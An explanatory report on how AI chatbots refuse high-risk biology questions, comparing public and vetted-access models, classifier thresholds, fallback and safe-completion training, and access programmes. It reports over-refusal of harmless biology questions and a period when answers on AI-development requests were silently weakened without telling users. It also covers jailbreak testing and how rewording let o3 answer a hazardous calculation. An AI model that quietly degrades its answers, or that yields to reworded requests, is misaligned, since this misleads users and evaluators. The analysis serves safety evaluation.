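# Refusals on high-risk scientific questions: public chatbots, trusted-access models and what each means for safety evaluation

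## What the two kinds of model are, and why evaluators care

An AI company can now sell one set of model weights as two products, one of which answers biology questions that the other does not. Weights are the numbers a language model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Anthropic sells such a pair. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos. Anthropic calls them "the same underlying model" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

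The two kinds of model differ in their safeguards, meaning everything that limits harmful answers: training that makes the model decline, separate programs that screen requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of how people use the model. Anyone can use the public version of a model, which has all the company's safeguards on. A trusted-access version has some of them reduced or removed, and the company offers it only to people or organisations it has checked.

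The difference between the two models hardly shows in most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks that a model carries out alone, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. But Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but none for Fable 5.2 on a test of protein design.

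Giving Fable the same protein problems through an ordinary account would mostly test its safeguards and reveal very little about how well the underlying model can design a protein. Anyone trying to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon faces the same difficulty, with more at stake.

### Dual-use questions and refusals

Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge and work, which can serve both legitimate research and serious harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a virologist at a vaccine company and someone planning to spread a virus would both need answers about growing viruses. Anthropic, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), adds the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the toxic components that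 make blood pressure crash. The wording of a question often doesn't show which kind of person is asking, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

A refusal is a response in which the system declines to answer or withholds part of the answer. It can come from refusal training, which teaches the model to decline, or from a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Some products have a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model and gives the user that model's answer instead of a refusal.

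Over-refusal means declining a request that the system should have answered. This definition is easy to apply to a student who asks how to read a blood test, and much harder to apply to a virologist doing legitimate vaccine work. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to let through more everyday health and teaching questions. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic counts a blocked harmless question as a false positive, but it considers blocking dual-use research to be what the classifier is meant to do. The virologist would call that over-refusal, so the two could disagree about how often the model is wrong even when looking at the same log of requests.

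Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The comparison is usually with the internet, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives little uplift. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in a hypothetical scenario. One group had only the internet, the other also had Claude without its safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, since writing a plan requires neither materials nor laboratory skill.

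Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance on a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise among the things that change how well a model does. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (2026), published with the model's release, reports that in chemistry tests the model provided more capability when the user had more expertise and when more effort went into elicitation. Poor elicitation leads an evaluator to understate what a model can do, most severely when the evaluator accepts a refusal and scores it as zero.

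### Three meanings of "research-grade"

People may call a model "research-grade" because it was built for science. The best-known example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Others include protein and genomic language models, which train on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. They can be powerful in expert hands. CSIS describes a project in which researchers used genomic language models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable. To do this, they needed specially tuned models, computational filtering and a great deal of laboratory screening.

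The same label can also mean a general model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users, such as Mythos. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI. The company gives selected institutions more detailed responses in dual-use areas but still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. OpenAI calls this a less restricted version of its services, so the weights may or may not differ from those behind the public product. A model can also be both specialised and limited to vetted users, like GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model that OpenAI offers to approved organisations.

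A company trains a helpful-only model to follow instructions but does not train it to refuse. Companies keep these models for testing and do not sell them. Anthropic used one for the expert red-teaming of Mythos 5 (in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help), for the uplift trials, and for its automated tests on known biological weapons. This model was an earlier snapshot, so its weights were not exactly the ones customers received. Anthropic did not directly compare it with the released model but expects the two to have had broadly similar risk-relevant capabilities.

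| Kind of model | Weights, compared with the public version | Safeguards | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised scientific model | Different | Vary from developer to developer | Mostly researchers |
| Trusted-access version | The same for Fable and Mythos; can differ elsewhere | Fewer than on the public version | Vetted people and organisations |
| Helpful-only model | Different, with no training to refuse | Off for the test | The company's evaluators and testers it invites |

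Fable and Mythos share weights, so any refusal training that went into those weights is in both products. Mythos differs in lacking safety classifiers that run alongside the model, as Anthropic tells developers in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The model itself can therefore still refuse a vetted biologist's question, even without those classifiers.

Whether a model is specialised or general has also become a less useful guide to its risk. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a small virus that carries gene therapies into cells. It reports that its Mythos-class models, using biological reasoning alone, beat dedicated protein language models, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. This was one task, and a simple one by the standards of the field,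 but it is a reason not to assume that a general chatbot is worse at biology than a specialised model.

### What an evaluation can be about

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a person could do with a model's full help. CSIS insists that the evaluation must consider who that person is. The same model creates very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme that already has laboratories and staff, so an evaluator should ask what the model adds to the tools each of them already has.

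A safeguard evaluation tests what users can obtain from a model with its safeguards on, whether they ask plainly or work hard to get past them. For example, before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours attacking its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing them that works for all kinds of requests. This testing did not measure how capable the model was without its safeguards.

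Anthropic tests Mythos 5 to measure the underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to see what an ordinary user gets. Its system card marks which of the two each result belongs to. Outside evaluators with just a public account can test only Fable 5.

The central problem for evaluators is that a refusal is easily mistaken for evidence about a model's ability, when it shows only what the model will not do for that user at that time. The clearest example is in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had identical weights but only the Mythos scores measured what those weights could do. On tests of skills such as writing code to exploit a software flaw, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-most-capable model at the time. When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block, Fable made no progress. With fallback on, it performed about as well as Opus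 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the flagged requests.

"This user" and "today" both matter in that formulation. A vetted customer may get an answer to a question that Fable declines for everybody else. The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. An evaluator who had recorded the July fallbacks as gaps in the model's knowledge would have seen many of those gaps close within a day because the classifier had changed, not the model's knowledge.

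Conversely, a high score from a model without safeguards does not show that a member of the public can get the same help. Whether that matters depends on which attackers one is worried about. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Fable's refusals would not protect against an actor that had done this.

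### From broad refusals to separate tiers

The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 relied mainly on refusal training, which often made them turn down harmless questions because the wording sounded alarming, or avoid a sensitive subject altogether. They probably had less dangerous help to withhold than current models do. A 2023 experiment, which Anthropic cites in its post on biorisk, found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans that people wrote with language models and plans they wrote with the internet alone.

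In 2025 the companies added stronger, more targeted safeguards for biology and tied them to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a company's own safety policy, at which the company is supposed to apply stronger protections. Anthropic now has two for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel weapon.

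When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give that kind of help to people with a basic science background. As a precaution, it turned on protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, including classifiers that monitored requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online. Neither measure was aimed at biologists with ordinary questions.

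In 2026 refusals became broad again, this time deliberately. Anthropic first gave Mythos-class capabilities only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, then released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable 5 handed almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow block because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. A more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to launch with one that it knew would catch harmless requests.

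That choice hurt researchers, and Anthropic offered them a separate access tier as a remedy. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it promised a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. By November it was taking applications for Mythos 5.2 from life-science organisations through a verification programme. The public version had meanwhile become somewhat less restrictive. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

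## Where a refusal is produced: training, classifiers and fallback

When a researcher at a vaccine company asks a chatbot why her virus cultures are yielding less than she expected, several pieces of software handle her question before she gets a reply. Most of them can change what she receives. They use different information, and different people control them.

| Layer | What it has to go on | Who can change it |
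| --- | --- | --- |
| Account settings | Who the customer is, and any vetting | The company |
| System prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation | Nothing of its own; the model reads it along with the question | The company in its own apps, developers in theirs |
| Input classifier | The request | The company |
| The model itself | The system prompt and the conversation | The company, by further training |
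| Output classifier | The model's answer | The company |
| Fallback | The flagged request | The company in its own apps, developers in theirs |

### One question on its way through

Whether classifiers restrict the researcher depends first on her account. Anthropic already exempted some customers from an earlier generation of classifiers, after manually checking that the organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. If the researcher's employer had such an exemption, the classifiers would not restrict her. On an ordinary account, the classifiers are on and she cannot turn them off.

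The system prompt matters most when a company writes its refusal rules there, as xAI does for its Grok models. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a policy that instructs the model to decline requests showing clear intent to cause severe harm, with particular emphasis on chemical, biological and other weapons. xAI found that Grok 4 reasoned about the policy before replying and refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included it. In tests, Grok 4 answered at most about 1% of such requests, even when xAI added attacks meant to get round the policy. But the test requests all showed obvious criminal intent. The vaccine researcher has shown no intent to cause harm, so this policy alone should not make Grok 4 refuse her question.

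The input classifier comes next. Her question about low yields might well pass xAI's narrow filters, which target biological and chemical weapons. Fable's classifier covers all of virology, so it would probably flag the question immediately, and Fable itself would not answer.

If nothing flags the request, the model can answer it, decline it or answer part of it. An output classifier then screens what the model wrote. It can catch hazardous answers to innocent-looking questions that screening the question alone would miss.

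The result of a block depends on the product, account type and interface the researcher uses. In Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers instead, and she sees a notice about the switch. Developers who build Claude into their own software use the API. According to claudekit's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the release, the API marks a blocked request as a refusal, and the developer chooses whether to retry it on another Claude model. The same question can therefore get a full Opus answer in the app but no answer through the API. The API also sends the refusal with the status code for a successful request, so an evaluator whose script checks only for errors could record it as an ordinary answer.

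Monitoring continues after the reply. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic made 30-day data retention mandatory for all traffic on Mythos-class models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. It has since offered eligible business customers arrangements without data retention. Monitoring can affect how the company later tunes its classifiers.

An evaluator can at least tell when a biology fallback has happened. At launch, Fable 5 also restricted requests for help developing advanced AI models, but it weakened those answers without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic replaced it within about a day with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Hidden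 weakening is worse for an evaluator than a refusal because she can't distinguish a deliberately poor answer from a lack of knowledge.

### Training a model to refuse, and training it to answer safely

Refusal training changes the model's weights by training it on requests paired with the behaviour the developer wants, so that it complies with some and declines others. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is weak because the decision depends on the intent the model infers from the prompt. These OpenAI researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered in full the request that read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright the one that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

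OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, focuses on the safety of the answer instead. In the first stage, the model learns from example responses written with reference to OpenAI's safety policy. It learns to choose among a direct answer, a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Two other models grade each answer. One gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the answer fully complies with the policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

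*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose the vaccine researcher had asked about a dangerous pathogen. With invented scores, a complete laboratory protocol might get 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of why cultures underperform, with advice on whom to consult, might get 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for the highest reward, 0.6. Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, an answer that gets 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them, the protocol would get 0.9, close to the bare refusal's 1.1.

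OpenAI also changed the underlying policy, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for instance through step-by-step procedures or troubleshooting.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they trained to differ only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, which another model graded.

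The biology evaluation used 620 prompts, including harmless questions that looked dangerous. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Its unsafe biology answers were also less severe, with 14.7% rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 can't isolate the effect of safe-completion training, because GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model.

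Part of the helpfulness gain comes from how helpfulness was scored. Under the graders' rubric, a flat refusal scores 1, the lowest score, and a reply that only offers safety education or explains the risks scores 2. A model that replaces flat refusals with explanations of the risks will therefore gain a point, even if a biologist learns nothing she can use. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over answers that the grader judged safe.

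Human reviewers provide some independent support. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour in general. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the automatic grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the safe-completion model, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

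OpenAI put safe completions into GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues had given "never answer virology requests" as an example of an overly conservative rule. Ten months after the GPT-5 release, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a similar rule, enforced by a classifier outside the model.

Safe completion limits how much detail a capable model gives, while fallback passes the question to a less capable model, Opus, which may answer as fully as it can within its own safeguards. Safe completion depends on the model distinguishing harmless detail from dangerous detail every time, in a field where it may draw on more knowledge than the people who wrote the policy have. Fallback doesn't require the strongest model to make that judgement, but it blocks a great many people who pose no risk.

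### How written rules become a classifier

A classifier like the one that would stop the vaccine researcher's question starts as a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic calls this document a constitution. For the biology classifier, such rules have to allow help with reading a blood test but block virology research.

The developer then needs examples of both hazardous and harmless requests. Real hazardous requests are rare, so developers usually have a language model write many synthetic ones, along with harmless requests that resemble them. They train the classifier on these examples until it can sort requests it has never seen. The classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer has chosen.

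Imagine 10,000 biology requests, of which 20 are hazardous and 9,980 harmless. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Block when the score is above | Hazardous requests blocked | Hazardous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops five more hazardous requests and blocks 370 more harmless ones, or 74 for each hazardous request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.1 stops only two more hazardous requests and blocks another 2,600 harmless ones, or 1,300 for each. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed hazard would be. Anthropic thought that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic, and on that view even lowering the threshold to 0.1 may be worthwhile.

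Because hazardous requests are rare, most blocked requests are harmless even when the classifier works well. At the middle threshold, the system blocks 417 requests, of which 17 (about 4%) are hazardous. A block is therefore very weak evidence that the person asking meant harm.

Better training can reduce the number of harmless requests a classifier blocks without letting many more hazardous ones through. If a retrained classifier gave ordinary health questions lower scores, it might still stop 19 of the 20 hazardous requests at the lowest threshold while blocking 450 harmless ones instead of 3,000. Changes can also increase false positives, however. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it, the company added a new cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

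None of this would help the vaccine researcher. The example has only two kinds of request and leaves out the dual-use research that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A more accurate classifier would be better at recognising her question as virology, so it would block it more reliably. She needs Anthropic to change either the rules or the safeguards on her account.

### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

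At launch, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, handled most of the biology and chemistry requests sent to Fable 5. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. Separate classifiers covered cybersecurity and distillation, the practice of training a rival model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is almost no guide to how often biologists trigger them, because most people use Fable for something other than biology. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the average could still be below 5%.

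Early users found that harmless questions could trigger the classifier. The day after the launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to the weaker model. By the time he published, the same question got a normal answer. This is one question from one user, but it suggests that Anthropic was adjusting the classifier within days. But complaints continued through the summer. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes users whose harmless requests set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session in the middle of a task.

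Some of this was intentional, because the classifier blocks not only harmful and dual-use requests but also a safety margin of requests that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. At launch that margin was very wide. To narrow it, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gave no figure for how often it did. The public therefore knows much more about the fall in blocked questions than about any change in how much hazardous content the classifier misses.

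Anthropic has described the size of that fall in two ways. The August figure of about 85% covered all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that the safeguards fired 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These two measures could imply very different numbers of remaining fallbacks. For example, suppose 100 requests fell back at launch, 60 of them elementary questions and 40 from professional research. An 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 15. An 85% cut in only the elementary ones would leave 49, made up of 9 elementary questions and all 40 research requests.

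Both descriptions could be true if almost everyone who triggered a fallback in June was asking an elementary question, which is possible for a product with so many ordinary users. The September wording is safer to rely on because it matches what Anthropic set out to change. Under either description, a professional virologist would probably have noticed little difference.

By August the fallback for flagged biology requests had improved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. If the classifier blocked a virologist's question in both June and August, the two answers would have come from different models, and an evaluator would learn nothing about Fable by comparing them.

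Version 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security reported that biology blocks fell by about a further 40%, and blocks of all kinds by about 55%, in Anthropic's early testing across the Claude app and two of its work tools, Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic described the safeguards as no less robust than before. The 40% figure is weaker evidence than the August figure because it comes from a press report of the company's own preliminary test.

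Combining the two reductions, so that 100 fallbacks become 15 in August and then 9 after a further 40% cut, could be misleading. The August figure may describe only elementary questions, and the two tests did not necessarily cover the same products. The mix of questions may also have shifted, since biologists who know that Fable will block their questions have little reason to keep asking them.

Each version of Mythos shares its underlying model with the Fable version of the same number, but the safeguards on Mythos vary. At the June launch, Anthropic's cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, while the version promised to biologists kept them. By September, Anthropic was describing the life-science version of Mythos 5.1 as having safeguards designed for professional research and development, with all other safeguards still in place. An evaluator reporting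 a result "for Mythos" therefore needs to specify which set of safeguards was in use.

Mythos can still refuse requests by itself, whichever classifiers Anthropic lifts. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused harmful requests that involved writing code or operating a computer about as often as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two other Anthropic models. These were not biology requests, so the tests don't show how often Mythos refuses a vetted virologist.

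### When a user claims to be a researcher

If the vaccine researcher adds a sentence about who she is, it should make little difference to whether the model gives her restricted detail. The policy behind OpenAI's safe completions is based on what the response would enable, and stating a job title doesn't change what a protocol contains. However, Yuan and colleagues explain that if a user expresses a clear wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

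xAI's published policy also turns on clear signs of harmful intent, and xAI concedes that a model often has too little context to tell malice from curiosity. A borderline question can pass that policy without any credentials. The company's separate filters then look for detailed information or substantial help with critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and a claimed profession doesn't make such information any less detailed.

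An unverified claim is unreliable mainly because anyone can make one. Yuan and colleagues note that people seeking dangerous help often describe their requests as security research or coursework. A claim is useful evidence only if honest people are more likely to make it than dishonest ones.

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a virology question and 10 of them mean harm. If 60% of the honest ones mention a research job and 90% of the malicious ones do, then 5,994 honest people and 9 malicious people make the claim. The malicious share among those who claim to be researchers is 0.15%, slightly higher than the 0.1% in the whole group. Now suppose the company checks credentials, and the check passes 90% of the honest people and only one of the ten malicious ones. The malicious share among those who pass falls to about 0.01%. (These figures are invented too.)

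The same arithmetic is also a reason not to ignore claims altogether. In the example, more than 99.8% of the people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and a system that disregards what they say will frustrate nearly all of them. For low-risk questions that seems unjustified, because believing a liar would do little damage. Someone who claims to be a nurse and asks about a routine clinical matter should get an answer whether or not the claim is true. Anthropic's August update roughly follows this logic. Anthropic promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, but the change it described was to the content the classifier allows, with no check on who is asking.

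The possible damage is much greater in virology, so the same tolerance for false claims is harder to defend. Anthropic therefore checks credentials before it relaxes the safeguards on an account, because at that stage it can examine an organisation rather than rely on what a user says in a chat.

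## Who is given the less restricted version, and on what conditions

If the vaccine researcher wants fuller answers about growing viruses, her employer will normally have to apply for access. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes in which an organisation describes itself and its planned work, and the AI company decides whether to relax some safeguards or provide a different model. Google seems to rely more on partnerships it arranges itself. All three publish more about who can get access than about what the model will still refuse to tell approved users.

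### OpenAI's four programmes

Two of OpenAI's programmes cover its general models. The company links the first, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, to the biology safeguards it introduced with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

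The second is a Trusted Access tier for biology, which has a public application form. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a vaccine company could justify questions about virus cultures much more easily than an advertising agency could. Approved uses range from vaccine and diagnostic development to regulatory paperwork and supervised teaching, but each customer may do only what it described in its application. OpenAI doesn't explain on either page how this tier differs from the Special Access Program, or whether an institution would need both.

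GPT-Rosalind is a separate model that OpenAI released in April 2026 as a research preview for business customers in the United States, and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Early customers included Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as finding literature and designing protocols. An approved laboratory might still prefer a general model for some of its work, because GPT-Rosalind did not beat GPT-5.4 on the other five tasks.

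OpenAI expects organisations that use GPT-Rosalind to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment. The announcement doesn't specify which biology requests the model refuses or mention a system card. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5, so outsiders have more information on this point about Anthropic's restricted model than about OpenAI's.

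The fourth programme, Rosalind Biodefense, started in late May 2026. OpenAI pays for access to GPT-Rosalind for developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks, and qualified developers from any country can apply. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also describes access for selected US government bodies and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help it identify better candidates for medical countermeasures. OpenAI is also extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up the development of vaccines against epidemics.

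### Anthropic, Google and the UK laboratory

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026 it was still setting up access with the US government and had only just enrolled its first participants. At the same time, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions. Anthropic said these would not get biologists and chemists past Fable's blocks, and that they would have to keep using the weaker Opus models for professional research.

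Organisations can now register on Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, and Anthropic promises to contact those that may be eligible. The product page for Mythos names the verification programme but doesn't list what an applicant has to prove. The closest thing to published criteria is the manual check that Anthropic described in 2025 for customers it exempted from its earlier classifiers. The current check may be stricter, since the model is far more capable.

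Google announced its own biosecurity programme in July 2026 with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year and was widening access to its models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the researchers are to use Google's latest models to help design vaccines and other countermeasures.

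All three companies are also involved in the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that the British government announced in October 2026. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, which will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. According to the official announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, OpenAI is committing £100 million in computing and model credits and offering trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic is committing up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. These contributions are mostly in kind, so their value to the lab depends on how much it uses the models.

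Google DeepMind makes a weaker promise, to collaborate on research and "look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini and specialised scientific models. If all three competing companies follow through, one British organisation will be able to use the restricted models of each. Whether scientists at partner institutions can use them through the lab will matter a good deal to smaller British groups that could not get approval on their own.

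The table compares how organisations get access. "Not stated" means that the programme's page or announcement, or in Google's case the coverage of it, leaves the point unclear.

| Programme | Model, compared with the public version | Who qualifies | What the company checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Special Access Program | Less restricted service; whether the weights differ is not stated | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and intended use |
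| OpenAI Trusted Access for biology | General models; the change in safeguards is not stated | Organisations doing biology research | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, fit with the institution's mission |
| GPT-Rosalind | Separate life-science model | Eligible organisations worldwide | Public benefit, governance, security |
| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind | Developers of biodefence tools worldwide; selected US and allied government partners | Public benefit or an approved mission; further checks not stated |
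| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Same weights as Fable, different safeguards | Life-science organisations | Current criteria not stated |
| Google trusted access | Latest models; whether weights or safeguards differ is not stated | Researchers, governments and biosecurity partners that Google trusts | Not stated |

### What a customer agrees to

OpenAI asks customers in its Trusted Access tier to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A named person must monitor how staff use the programme, and the customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

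The customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if its use of the programme breaks the terms and a third party brings a claim. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this condition are exempt. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". OpenAI therefore leaves much of the daily supervision and some of the financial risk to the customer, while keeping the final decision on access for itself.

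Anthropic's published terms deal more with logging. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, and a drug company may not want details of an unpublished molecule on somebody else's servers for that long. To meet that concern, Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would automatically monitor prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers who already had a no-retention arrangement keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists.

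If Anthropic suspects that a customer has broken its rules, it can issue a warning or slow, suspend or close the account. But its *Usage Policy* states that a block does not in itself mean the user has violated the policy.

A customer can also lose access without doing anything wrong. Between the releases of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A laboratory that builds a long project around one of these models relies on decisions by both the company and a government.

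| Programme | What stays blocked | What the company logs, and for how long | Who can withdraw access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Special Access Program | Weaponisation and other acute risks | OpenAI monitors for abuse; retention period not stated | Not stated on the programme page |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for biology | The contract forbids unapproved uses; what the model refuses is not stated | Not stated; the customer must report misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI, at its sole discretion |
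| GPT-Rosalind, including Rosalind Biodefense | Not stated; the announcements describe no refusal policy | Not stated | Not stated in the announcements |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Safeguards outside the life sciences remain; the exact limits in biology are not stated | 30 days by default | Anthropic; US export controls have also interrupted access |
| Google trusted access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

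The most important gaps are in the column on what stays blocked. A company considering GPT-Rosalind can learn a lot about the security it must have in place, but it can't tell from the announcement whether the model would answer its virologists' questions.

### Why access goes to institutions

An AI company can't observe its users' laboratories, but when it approves a university or a vaccine manufacturer, it can rely on people there who do. Institutions that handle dangerous pathogens usually have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments before they begin, as well as safety staff and rules about who may enter each room. OpenAI counts such controls in an applicant's favour. An institution can also sign a contract and pay damages if it breaks it, and employees who misuse the model risk losing their jobs.

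Approving institutions also saves effort, because the company can do one check instead of judging dozens of scientists separately. It would also know much more about an established organisation with published research and a safety record than about an individual.

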